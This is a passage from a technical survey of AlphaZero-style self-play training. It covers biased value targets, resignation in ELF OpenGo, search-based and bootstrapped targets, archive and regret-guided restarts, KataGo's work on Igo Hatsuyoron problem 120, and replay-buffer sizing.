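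Whether the error shrinks depends on Black's search after White's try. Each game that reaches this position starts a new search from it, with fresh noise on the priors. If the winning reply gets several visits and the value network scores the resulting position well for Black, the search visits the reply more. Training then raises its prior, Black plays it more often, and p grows. Black's wins bring White's average result down to 0.4 at p = 0.3 and to 0 at p = 0.5. But the search may stop visiting the reply after one poor evaluation. Black then plays it only when the random choice among visited moves selects it, perhaps once in 800 games. White's average result is then nearly +1, and training on further games moves the network's estimate closer to that value.

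Even when new games start to correct the value, the correction can stop halfway. White prefers the forcing line to the draw only while its expected result, 1 − 2p, is above 0, where p is the chance that Black finds the reply. Once Black finds the reply about half the time, White starts choosing the draw and few new games reach the position. Its value may then stay near 0, a full point too high, unless noise or similar positions supply more evidence. The error is harmless until another line reaches the same position and White's alternative there is worse than a draw.

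### Moves played for variety

A second bias arises even without a blind spot, because z includes the effect of the moves that AlphaZero picks at random for variety. Suppose a position is won, but only if the winning side finds ten exact moves in a row, and it plays each of them 95% of the time. If any other move loses, that side wins 60% of the games and the value target averages +0.2. A position with many winning moves scores close to +1, so the network learns to rate easy wins above wins that require exact play.

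Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, point out that training on game results teaches the network the value of the exploring player, whereas the finished program always plays the move its search visited most. More exploration in training makes the discrepancy larger. When they replaced the network with a table in a small game, training with the original target failed to find the optimal policy, but training with a target that left out exploratory moves found it. Since a table can hold the right values, the network's limited capacity cannot explain the failure.

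### Resignation and the dip in ELF OpenGo

Most Go programs resign hopeless games during training to save time. The label for a resigned game comes from the program's own evaluation instead of from scoring the board under the rules. If the evaluation is wrong, the error enters the training data as the game's result.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from Facebook AI Research's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, which generated about 20 million self-play games on 2,000 graphics processors. Early in the main training run, the value loss dipped. The network was overestimating White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. Those resignations counted as White wins, which supported the overestimate.

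The loss could fall because one side wins more of the stored games, even though a falling loss normally means that the network is learning. If White wins 90% of the games and Black wins the rest, a network that ignores the board and always predicts +0.8 for White has an average squared error of 0.36. If each side wins half, the best constant prediction has an error of 1.

The developers fixed this by drawing training positions evenly from games that Black won and games that White won, so a constant prediction in White's favour no longer gave a low loss. The value loss recovered and stayed level for the rest of training. Tian and colleagues say that the imbalance could have become a feedback loop, so the episode shows the start of the loop but not how far it would have gone. They attribute a temporary weakness in the network's opening play to this early overfitting, as its choices in the first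 60 moves lagged behind its later moves for a while.

Sampling equal numbers of White and Black wins also introduces a distortion. If White wins 60% of well-played games, the balanced sample moves White's average from +0.2 to 0. White may have had an edge in ELF OpenGo, where it received the usual 7.5 points for moving second. A player with twice as many simulations as its opponent won 80–90% of games as White, but only 55–75% as Black. Still, a fixed distortion of this size is much less dangerous than one that grows with each round.

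ELF OpenGo already had a safeguard against early resignation. A program resigns when its value estimate falls below a threshold, say −0.9. To calibrate the threshold, AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end without resignation and measured how often a player who would have resigned went on to win, keeping that rate below 5%. ELF OpenGo aimed for the same 5% and adjusted its threshold using a sliding window of recent results. In his slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian notes that the adaptive threshold reacts with a delay. When the network's estimate of White's chances rises quickly, the window still contains results from networks with more moderate estimates. He calls a large replay buffer the key, presumably because one biased batch of games then makes up less of the data.

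Playing games out past the point of resignation catches only some mistaken resignations. It tests whether the player who would have resigned can win against an opponent using the same network. If Black would resign a won position because the search cannot find the winning move, Black will usually miss that move when the game continues, and the check will record the resignation as correct.

KataGo never resigns in self-play. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo uses fewer visits per move and stores fewer of the positions, down to one in ten. Wu reports that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and gives cleaner, less biased targets. Tian and colleagues had argued that resignation helps training because it leaves more of the network's capacity for the opening and middle game. By storing fewer positions from lopsided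 games, KataGo gets much of the same shift toward earlier play without assigning results to unfinished games.

### Training on the search's own value

Another way to reduce the noise is to train the value network on q, the average value at the root of the search, instead of z. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, October 2018) argued for doing this in the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a stronger one. A network that searches 800 positions is stronger than the same network without search, so the network with search can teach the network alone.

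The experiments in that post instead used a large, fully trained network to teach a smaller one on a fixed set of chess games. The student's policy loss was 1.546, compared with 1.591 when it learned without a teacher and 1.496 for the teacher. These results are good evidence for distillation from a better network, but they provide little evidence about a network that teaches itself round after round, where teacher and student can go wrong together. When Cyanogenoid tried a teacher of the same size as the student, the student learned faster but ended up no better.

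The post passes on a suggestion from developers at Oracle to train on the average of q and z, which is meant to keep q out of "a positive feedback loop to nonsensical values" and reduce the harm from the search's limited depth. In the refutation example, when White searches the lost position, the root noise does not help the search find Black's winning reply. If the search never visits that reply, every line it examines is a win for White, and q is close to +1. In that case q is a worse training target than the game results, which include the one game in ten that Black wins.

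| Value target for the lost position | White's search misses the refutation | White's search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Game result, on average | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Search value | about +1 | about −1 |
| Half of each | about +0.9 | about −0.1 |

The second column assumes that Black still finds the reply in only a tenth of the stored games. The search value is then a much better target, because it reflects the refutation before the players have learned to use it. A mixture of the two targets is a compromise that is slightly wrong in both cases.

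The search value also includes the results of exploratory visits. If 700 of 800 visits go to a move worth +0.5 and the other 100 test moves worth −0.5, the root average is 0.375, although the program would play the move worth +0.5. This problem affected *A0C* because its search trees were small, so it replaced the plain average with an estimate meant to leave out the exploratory visits. Willemsen and colleagues follow the most visited move at every step down the tree and use the value at the end of that path. This target has less bias, but it is noisier because each step relies on fewer visits than the one before. In Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game in which pawns race to the far side of the board, training with any of the three search-based targets was faster than training with game results and produced stronger play.

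*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical reason to use the root. Commonly, the search improves the policy, but values are updated only from the leaves of the tree. This procedure is not a contraction in general, meaning that a round of training need not bring the estimates closer to the right ones, and it may fail to converge. Backing up the return along the best path through the tree shrinks the error by a factor of γ^h per round, where γ is the discount factor and h is the depth of the tree. AlphaZero's games have γ = 1, so this factor gives no shrinkage.

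Results outside board games are mixed. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained MuZero on values from simulated games inside the search tree. This sped up early learning and raised the final reward in MiniGrid, a set of small navigation tasks. In other environments, the new target had to be combined with the ordinary one. The paper suggests that in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with rewards at every step, the search-based targets may have made the model settle quickly on a poor strategy.

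By 2026, researchers commonly used the search value as a training target. Oren and colleagues train their value network on the values of the moves that the search examined, weighted by the improved policy, and describe this as the modern target. A good move that the search skipped still contributes nothing to it.

### One-step targets without a tree

A simpler alternative drops both the game result and the tree search. Approximate value iteration looks one move ahead at every legal move and trains the network on the best value it finds:

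y(s) = max_a [R(s,a) − V(f(s,a))]

Here f(s,a) is the position after move a, R(s,a) is the result if that move ends the game and 0 otherwise, and the minus sign appears because V scores the new position from the opponent's point of view. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. The network collects positions by playing against itself, usually choosing the move it rates highest and sometimes a random one.

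In the refutation example, this target takes every reply into account, whatever its prior. If the network scores the position after Black's winning reply correctly, one round of training corrects the position before it, and the next round corrects White's lost position to −1. The target doesn't depend on p, the rate at which Black finds the reply in play. Random moves don't lower the target either, because it uses the best move even when the system plays another. But if the network scores the position after the refutation incorrectly, as it would after a queen sacrifice whose benefit appears nine moves later, the maximum comes from some other reply and the error remains.

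Researchers have long distrusted approximate value iteration, because combining bootstrapping, a neural network and learning from moves other than the current best can make values diverge. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) compared it with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex, where exact solvers supply the correct values. Both methods used the same kind of network and the same number of training positions and updates. None of the 20 runs of value iteration in either game diverged. Its final value error was lower than AlphaZero's in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move.

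In matches scored from −1 to +1, value iteration looking one move ahead got −0.09 against the 512-simulation AlphaZero in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. Boige and colleagues then kept AlphaZero's policy network and search but replaced its values with those from value iteration. This combination made fewer errors against the perfect solver at every search budget they tried.

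AlphaZero's higher value error could come from the noise of single game results, the bias of games between imperfect players, or both, and the experiment does not separate them. More games would reduce only the noise. The experiment used small, fully connected networks, which generalise less well on boards than the convolutional networks in most Go programs. However, in a check against an independently written AlphaZero program for Connect Four, the two programs performed at about the same level.

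Search still chose better moves in larger games. In Othello and 9×9 Go, value iteration without a tree lost to MiniZero's agents, which used 200 simulations per move, but those agents became stronger when they used its values instead of their own. Tian and colleagues once accidentally trained ELF OpenGo with almost no weight on the policy target. It reached amateur dan level, then improved extremely slowly. Good values help in Go, but a program also needs a policy network to guide its search.

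Boige and colleagues hypothesize that the training is so stable because the game has two players. Taking the maximum of several noisy values tends to select one that is too high. In a single-player problem, that excess passes from state to state and can build up. In a two-player game, a value that is too high for one player becomes too low for the opponent one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel. They have not tested this directly. It would not help with the refutation anyway, because that error starts from a wrong judgement of one kind of position.

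### More results from the same computation

Policy training needs a larger search budget than value training. A short search hardly departs from the priors, so the policy network learns little from it. Wu cites informal tests in which the best budget for policy learning in Go was not far from AlphaZero's 800 simulations. The value network benefits more from additional games, even if their quality is somewhat lower, which favors shorter searches. The first AlphaGo trained a decent value network on games that its policy network played without any search.

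KataGo addresses this with playout cap randomization. It runs a full search on a random quarter of turns and a fast search on the rest. The full search starts at 600 visits and the fast search at 100, rising to 1,000 and 200 after two days of training. Only fully searched positions go into the training data. At the initial settings, a turn averages 225 visits, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many finished games as using 600 visits on every turn. The number of policy targets falls by only a third, from one per 600 visits to one per 900.

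In two-day training runs, the mixture did better than fixed budgets of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 600 visits. Training without it took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) found that the mixture also helped a system that starts its games from varied positions. Starting this way makes the games shorter, so the system already produces more game results.

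KataGo turns off noise and other exploratory settings in its fast searches, which removes some of the bias that random moves put into z. But a search of 100 visits is more likely to miss a refutation than one of 600, so p may fall and the target for a tricky position may move further from the true value. Wu's tests measured overall strength, and there the gain from less noise clearly outweighed any such loss.

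### Starting from a random network

At the start of training, the network's values are meaningless, and training on targets built from them can fail completely. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero with bootstrapped values and no search. In each of their first three attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered, while the training loss stayed low. This can happen when the network is trained to value each position as the opposite of the next one. A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies that rule in every position except the one before the final move, which is a single position in a game of hundreds of moves.

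Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" phase, in which the network learned from the final results of games before switching to bootstrapped values. All three runs with this phase succeeded and all three without it failed, though six short runs are a small sample. After five months on seven graphics cards, the network without search settled at 5 dan on an online Go server. They estimate this at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

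AlphaZero avoids this collapse because it trains on real results from the first game. But its early searches still rely on random values, so they choose poor moves for the policy network to copy. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) had the search finish games with random moves and use the results in place of the network's values, only for the first five rounds of training. Some versions gave these random playouts full weight at first, then shifted the weight to the network step by step. The tests used 6×6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, with four stones in a row needed to win at Gobang. Most variants ended with higher Elo ratings than the standard system, and the weighted blends did so in all three games.

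Random playouts produce real game results, but from very bad play. If the opponent has 30 legal replies and only one refutes a move, a random opponent finds it one time in 30. Even with perfect play afterwards, the playouts would average +0.93 for a lost position. A trained network that finds the refutation more often than that gives a better estimate, so the weight on playouts has to fall as training goes on.

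## Which positions self-play visits, and methods for widening them

Whatever value target a system uses, it can learn directly only from positions in its training data. In self-play, the players' own moves determine those positions. The state distribution, meaning how often each kind of position occurs in the games, therefore depends on the current policy and shifts whenever training changes that policy.

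Suppose every game reaches a certain opening position. White plays a particular move there once in 1,000 games, and Black gives a particular reply one time in 100. The position after the reply then occurs in one game in 100,000, so KataGo's main run of 4.2 million games would contain it about 42 times. If the line needs one more move that the policy plays one time in 100, the run would probably never contain the position after that move.

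Training also gives a rare position little weight. Apart from noise in the results, the value loss is roughly

Σ_s d(s) · (v(s) − z̄(s))²

where d(s) is the share of training positions that are s, and z̄(s) is the average result from s. If the network is wrong by 1.8 on a position that makes up one millionth of the data, that position adds about 0.000003 to the loss. An error of only 0.01 spread over a tenth of the data adds 0.00001, three times as much.

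The search also depends on accurate values for these rare positions. With 800 simulations, it evaluates up to 800 new positions, and the game passes through only a few of them. Most of the others follow moves that the players reject, and the search uses the values of these positions to reject those moves. If the network underrates such a position, as it did the one after the queen sacrifice, the games may never produce the results that would correct it.

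### Noise and sampled moves

One of AlphaZero's two sources of variety is the Dirichlet noise that it mixes into the priors at the root. A parameter α controls how evenly the noise spreads over the legal moves, and a lower α concentrates most of the noise on fewer moves. Trudeau's thesis on search control lists AlphaZero's settings as 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

The other source is the choice of move after the search. For the first k moves of a game, AlphaZero draws move a with probability

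N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where N is the visit count and τ is called the temperature. With visits of 560, 200 and 40, a temperature of 1 gives chances of 70%, 25% and 5%. A temperature of 0.5 gives about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. After the first k moves, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

Move sampling and noise both make the players weaker, and both training targets reflect that weaker play. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling tuned these settings for the fastest learning. On 9×9 Go, the best AlphaZero sampled only its first two moves and gave the noise a weight of 0.1 instead of the original 0.25. In Connect Four, it sampled the first ten moves. When the number of distinct positions it visited is plotted against depth, the slope decreases abruptly at move ten, where the sampling stopped.

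Random moves are also a poor way to return to a particular position. Trudeau's thesis borrows two terms for this problem from Go-Explore, a method for video games that are hard to explore. Detachment means that the learner finds a promising position, but its policy then changes and no longer leads there. Derailment means that exploratory moves take the learner off the route to the position. If a position lies 20 moves into a game and the players follow each move on the route 95% of the time, they reach it in 36% of games.

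### Restarting from an archive

A board-game program knows the rules, so it can start a game from any legal position. Choosing those starting positions is called search control. Several of the convergence proofs assume that every position has some chance of being a starting point.

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. Each game begins from the normal starting position with probability λ, and otherwise from a random position in the archive. The system then plays as AlphaZero does, sampling the first k moves of each game, whichever position it began from. It can therefore explore late positions without playing random moves all the way to them.

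The experiments used two kinds of archive. One stores positions that occurred in self-play games. The other stores every non-terminal position from the search trees, using separate processes that always play complete games from the start. Some versions kept only the most recent positions, while others kept all positions or a random sample of them. Because an archive can hold several copies of a position, common positions still come up more often.

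After training, 30 networks of each type played one another. The four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 59% and 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four, and between 64% and 67% in 9×9 Go, where they had scored between 75% and 80% a third of the way through training. Against a separate search program, AlphaZero eventually caught up with Go-Exploit in 9×9 Go but levelled off lower in Connect Four. Different settings would have let AlphaZero reach the same level in Connect Four, but more slowly.

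Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, especially late in the game, but fewer near the beginning. Its value network also predicted results better on positions from complete 9×9 Go games, with an average squared error between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with AlphaZero's 0.29, even though AlphaZero had trained only on complete games. But each network predicted the results of its own games, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both players share. The gain may also come partly from Go-Exploit's shorter games, which supplied about twice as many results per training step. The experiments don't separate this from the effect of new positions.

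An archive of searched positions could, in principle, let the value network learn how games with the queen sacrifice end, even if the policy network never chooses it. If the search visits the sacrifice even once, the resulting position enters the archive, and a later game may start there. But a 40-move game with 800 simulations per move can add as many as 32,000 positions to the archive, so only about one restart in 32,000 would begin after the sacrifice, even if every game reached the position before it. The players would then still have to find the rest of the nine-move win.

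### Restarting where the evaluation was wrong

Most positions in an archive have little left to teach a strong network. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore choose starting positions by how badly the system misjudged them. For a game that ends at step T with result z, they define the regret of the position at step t as

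R(s_t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ_{i=t}^{T} (V(s_i) − z)²

where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at step i. Suppose the values over the last five moves of a game, all from White's side, are 0, 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9, and White loses. The regrets of these positions are about 1.49, 1.61, 1.07, 0.33 and 0.01, counting no error once the game has ended. Regret is highest at the second position, where the serious misjudgement begins.

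Positions in the search tree that never occurred in the game have no result, so the system needs a way to estimate their regret. Predicting it directly works poorly because nearly all regrets are close to zero and the high ones fall once training corrects them. Tsai and colleagues instead add a network output that gives each position a score γ, and train it with the loss

−log Σ_s ρ(s) · exp(R(s)), where ρ(s) = exp(γ_s) / Σ_s′ exp(γ_s′)

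The loss is lowest when ρ, which acts as a probability, concentrates on the positions with the highest regret, so the output only has to rank positions. Another output estimates the actual regret of a position that appears only in the tree.

After each game from the normal starting position, the system adds the top-ranked position to a buffer of 100 if its regret is higher than the lowest regret there. Half of all games then start from positions in the buffer, chosen with probability proportional to the tenth power of their regret. A position with twice the regret of another is therefore 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. After each restart, the system replaces the position's stored regret with the average of the old and new values.

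Tsai and colleagues trained small networks with 200 simulations per move, repeating each experiment twice. They rated the networks by playing them against an AlphaZero network from halfway through training, and also tested them against outside programs: KataGo for Go, MoHex for Hex, and an alpha-beta program for Othello.

| Game | Elo lead over AlphaZero | Elo lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's win rate against outside program | Go-Exploit's win rate | Regret-guided win rate |
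|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The regret-guided system led AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points and Go-Exploit by 89, which correspond to expected scores of about 61% and 62%. Go-Exploit was rated below AlphaZero in Go and Hex, but it did better than AlphaZero against KataGo and MoHex. The regret-guided system came first both in the ratings and against those two programs, so its advantage is easier to trust than the order of the other two systems.

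A second experiment began with a strong 9×9 Go network that had taken about 1,060 GPU hours to train. It won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. About 100 more GPU hours of AlphaZero training left the win rate at 70.2%, and Go-Exploit left it at 69.2%. Regret-guided training raised it to 78.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. This supports the idea that uniform restarts become less useful as a network improves, because few of the positions they pick are still difficult for it.

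In Go, the average regret of positions in the buffer also fell, from 0.655 when they entered to 0.296 when they left. Some of this fall would happen without learning, because the system selects positions after unusually surprising games, and the next game from the same position is usually less surprising.

The results from one Go position are better evidence that the network learned something. White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones because whichever side plays there first loses its own. The network's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. The improvement carried over to another position with the same structure, where the win rate rose from 47% to 85%.

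When 90% of games started from the buffer, performance in Hex improved early but became unstable towards the end of training. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the system was sampling recent self-play positions too often.

### When the result confirms the mistake

Regret compares an evaluation with a result, and the same network helps to produce both. In the earlier example, the network values a lost position at +0.8 for White because Black finds the winning reply in only one game in ten. For simplicity, we count only the error at that position. If Black finds the reply, the squared error is 3.24 and the position is a strong candidate for the buffer, but if Black misses it, the error is only 0.04.

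The system may soon drop the position even after Black has exposed the mistake once. If Black's play hasn't improved, the next game from it has a 90% chance of ending in a White win. If White wins, the stored regret falls to 1.64, the average of 3.24 and 0.04. Because the buffer raises regret to the tenth power, the system becomes about 900 times less likely to choose this position than one whose regret stayed at 3.24. A slower average or a lower power would keep the position in use for longer, but Tsai and colleagues tested both settings and got the best results with a power of ten.

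If Black never finds the reply, every game ends in a White win and the value network predicts close to +1. The regret is then close to zero, as it would be if White were really winning. The ranking output is trained on those regrets, so nothing trains it to pick out similar positions in the search tree. Such a self-reinforcing error therefore gets fewer restarts under regret-guided selection than under Go-Exploit, which ignores past results when it picks from its archive. High regret can also come from a random blunder in a position that the network already evaluates correctly.

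Restarting from the lost position can still help, because the noise in Black's search may lead it to the winning reply this time. If the search still doesn't visit that reply, or the network misjudges the position after it, another game repeats the wrong result. Someone then has to supply information from outside the self-play loop, such as an exact solver's result or a position that a person finds suspicious.

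### Learning the end of the game first

Results are more reliable near the end of a game, where the search can reach the final position. A late-start curriculum therefore starts games close to the end and moves the starting point back as the player improves. According to Tsai and colleagues, Florensa and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for tasks that reward the learner only for reaching a goal. In the stone game, the player would learn small piles before large ones.

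*Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents* (Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson, 2023) describes a method, LATE, that has a similar effect while still playing every game from the beginning. LATE sets a weight w between 0 and 1 for each move number and round of training. The search uses w times the full number of simulations, and training multiplies the position's loss by w. In Connect Four, where a game lasts at most 42 moves, w reaches one half at about move 31 at the start of training. By round 50 it reaches one half at about move 21, and by round 100 it is close to 1 from the first move.

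Checking the training labels against an exact Connect Four solver showed that errors in the game results shrank towards the end of the game, and that they shrank more from early to late moves than from early to late rounds of training. In games against a perfect player, starting from 25 positions four moves into the game, only the LATE programs finished nearly level. In Breakthrough, the LATE programs matched the standard system's final strength with about 20% of its training computation.

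Björnsson and colleagues set LATE's weights by hand to suit the length of each game, but mostly left the competing methods at their default settings, so the size of its lead is uncertain. They also changed search effort and loss weight together, so each one's contribution is unclear. Regret-guided training produced a partly similar curriculum without a schedule. On 9×9 Go, it initially favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, then earlier ones as the network improved.

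Starting games from late positions doesn't guarantee that those positions are relevant, however. If weak players produce the endgames, the system may master endings that good players never reach and miss those that follow from strong openings it has not yet found.

### KataGo's varied openings

KataGo varies its self-play games in several ways. It samples the opening moves of each game directly from the policy network, without search. The number of these moves is random and averages about 14 on a full-size board. KataGo also varies the board size, the rules and the komi, which is the number of points White receives for moving second. In 5% of games, Black gets extra moves as a handicap.

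KataGo varies the opening in 5% of its self-play games to reach positions that its search would not. At an early point in the game, it picks between 3 and 10 random moves, evaluates each once with the network, and plays the best of them. It then adjusts the komi to make the position fair and finishes the game. This adds unusual openings without filling the data with hopeless ones, although KataGo relies on the network's own score prediction to judge what is fair.

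The other procedure applies to 2.5% of positions. KataGo tries an alternative move, usually drawn from the policy network, then runs a full search for the opponent and stores the search result as a training example. This addresses tempting moves that lose to a single neglected reply, because the reply is now a candidate move at the root of the search. No full game follows, so KataGo uses the search's own value in place of a game result, and if the search misses the reply, the training example repeats the error.

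One branch in twenty uses a completely random move. In a position with 250 legal moves, the chance that KataGo tries a particular move this way is one in 200,000. The procedure therefore tries very few of the game's possible moves and depends on the network to generalise from them.

Wu thought that, beyond the minimum randomness training needs, these variations probably had little effect on overall strength. He added them mainly so that KataGo could analyse amateur games, in which both players make mistakes that self-play would not produce. Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's openings and branching to an AlphaZero system for Connect Four and found that it learned slightly faster, though the improvement was much smaller than Go-Exploit's. Such averages are weak evidence about rare positions, which can be far outside ordinary play, as in one famous Go problem.

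### Igo Hatsuyoron problem 120

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a collection of 183 Go problems that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled in 1713 for his best students. Many players consider problem 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board, and the task is to find the best result for both sides with Black to move. Some early choices affect the outcome up to 100 moves later.

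The position centres on a hanezeki, an extremely rare formation. A string of more than a dozen stones has only one empty point left next to it, so the opponent could capture it in one move, but capturing at the wrong time loses a race between other large groups. Capturing such a string is nearly always right in ordinary games, so the lesson learned from them is wrong here.

Programs trained on ordinary games, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, failed almost completely at the problem. They missed key moves and couldn't judge the race precisely enough. Wu then trained KataGo's strongest network for another week on 28 GPUs, according to an account published by Jane Street, the trading firm where he developed KataGo. About 70% of the training games started from positions in the problem. The rest were ordinary games, which he kept so that the network would still play those well.

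About a sixth of the problem games started from the original position. The others started at random points in variations from earlier human analysis, or in lines that KataGo had preferred during the first days of training. Variations multiply as they go deeper, so a uniform choice would have picked mostly positions near the end of the game. Wu weighted the choice so that each move number came up about equally often. He gave KataGo the positions but not the human analysts' judgments of them.

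Wu also changed the komi to make winning depend on exact play. Under a fixed komi, a side ahead by 20 points can waste 10 without changing the result, so the value target doesn't reflect the mistake. He set the komi in each starting position to the value that KataGo currently estimated to be fair, with a small random variation. Losing one or two points could then change the result.

In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a forum discussion opened by Cassandra (2019), Wu described the order in which the network learned. It quickly lost its worst habits from ordinary play. For much of the middle of the week, though, KataGo's main line was a group of variations that ended in a complicated fight. It eventually found tactical moves that refuted those variations, including some that the human analysts did not seem to have recorded.

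While that misjudgement lasted, it changed which positions the games reached. The network rated the variations as a huge win for Black, so White began to avoid the hanezeki by deviating within the first ten moves, and often lost by 5 to 10 points as a result. If every game had started from the original position, the system would have had little chance to discover that avoiding the hanezeki was a mistake. But about 58% of all its games began inside the recorded variations, so it continued to get results from the positions White was avoiding. That probably helped it recover, although Wu did not run a comparison without those starts. Jane Street's account leaves open whether training from the original position alone would get stuck.

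Human analysts had found an important but awkward-looking Black move, the guzumi, that gains only a little territory. Wu noticed KataGo strongly recommending the move only in the last two days of training, after it had learned to handle the larger fights. Before then, errors worth dozens of points would have hidden such a small gain.

By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising human moves and proposed three new variations. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by 2, or at least by 1. Early human study seemed to support these moves, but the network still misjudged some lines badly and sometimes needed tens of thousands of simulations to find the right move. According to KataGo's release note, users should not trust the network's score prediction on the problem, and the network is probably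 weaker than the standard one in ordinary games.

Volunteers continued the work with a larger KataGo network. One of them trained it for 11 months, mostly on two consumer graphics cards, and reported in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that a human collaborator had found new weaknesses in its play. According to the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, the run ended in February 2022 with a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by 1 point. KataGo found that line in less than four months, and the line did not change in the next seven, although the volunteers tried several ways to make KataGo explore alternatives.

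The website calls the problem "potentially" solved and says that a crucial move may still be missing. The main line has not changed in seven months, which is reassuring mainly because the volunteers were looking for alternatives. A self-reinforcing error would also leave the main line unchanged, so stability alone is weak evidence.

Wu later used a similar approach for 9×9 Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says the general network's evaluations kept changing and it kept refuting its own lines when he tried to build an opening book. He trained it for a few more months on 9×9 games alone, with the games starting from a much wider range of positions, including many it had misjudged. The network improved a great deal, but the book still contains many side lines with win rates of around 70%, where perfect play would give a definite result.

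## Replay data and network updates: overfitting, stale data and forgetting

A position in the replay buffer affects the network only when it is sampled for training. The buffer's size determines how long the position stays available, and the number of network updates per new game determines how often it is sampled before it leaves the buffer.

### How often training uses a position

Suppose the buffer holds N positions, each update trains on a batch of b of them, and g new positions arrive between updates. A position stays for N/g updates, and each update picks it with a probability of about b/N. On average, training therefore uses it

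(N/g) × (b/N) = b/g

times. The buffer size cancels out. A buffer twice as large keeps each position twice as long but draws it half as often.

ELF OpenGo's main run produced about 13 games per update, with batches of 2,048 positions and a buffer of 500,000 games. If a game has 200 positions, each update adds about 2,600 new positions, and training uses each position an average of 0.79 times during the roughly 38,000 updates it stays in the buffer. Because positions are drawn at random, about 45% leave the buffer unused. If a search finds an important refutation in only one game, there is nearly an even chance that the policy network never trains on it.

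More updates per game would waste fewer positions, but all the positions from a game share one result. Training uses each result about 158 times at 13 games per update, and would use it about 410 times at 5. The value network can then overfit, lowering its loss by memorising the results of particular games, which doesn't help it judge new positions. Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when the ratio fell well below 10 games per update, and they considered severe overfitting the likely cause. They therefore kept to a single training machine, since a second one would have added updates without adding games.

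The same calculation works for other systems, including a chess program that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained on eight graphics cards:

| System | Games per update | Batch size | Positions drawn per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 2,048 | 293 |
| Braun's chess program | 8 | 2,048 | 257 |
| ELF OpenGo | 13 | 2,048 | 158 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 30 | 4,096 | 137 |
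| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 63 | 4,096 | 65 |

AlphaGo Zero and Braun's program both learned with far fewer than 10 games per update, so ELF OpenGo's limit is not a general rule. AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected copies of its positions, which makes a game harder to memorise. As the table shows, AlphaZero's batches were twice as large as ELF OpenGo's, so its ratio of 30 games per update in Go is equivalent to 15 at ELF OpenGo's batch size.

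The risk of overfitting is greatest at the start of a run, when the replay buffer is nearly empty. ELF OpenGo split its buffer into 50 queues and required at least 200 games in each. Without that minimum, the network often overfitted to a handful of games before more arrived.

### Old games and lost lessons

A large buffer contains games by weaker versions of the program. For example, the network values the lost position at +0.8 for White because Black finds the only winning reply in one game in ten. If Black improves and finds it half the time, new games average 0. But if half of the stored games that reach the position are old, the value target still averages +0.4. The policy targets from old games are also out of date, because they come from searches that used an older network.

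A small buffer removes such games sooner, but it also discards useful examples that the current players no longer produce. Once Black punishes White's mistake reliably, White stops entering the line. When the last examples leave the buffer, the network no longer trains on the position, and updates for other positions can shift its estimated value back towards +0.8. A system can forget how to counter an abandoned strategy in the same way.

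*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured this trade-off in Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without a tree search. Small buffers caused heavy and unstable forgetting, and intermediate sizes performed best. The best size for an AlphaZero-style system is less clear. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a chess system that kept only the previous 1 million positions and drew at most 30 positions per game on average, because neighbouring positions are so similar. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero kept the latest 1 million games, on the order of a hundred times as much data. Both systems became very strong, so a wide range of buffer sizes seems to allow strong play.

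Braun let the buffer grow from 600,000 to as many as 20 million positions. The small early buffer discarded the weakest games quickly, and the larger later one kept more variety.

### Unsteady progress in ELF OpenGo

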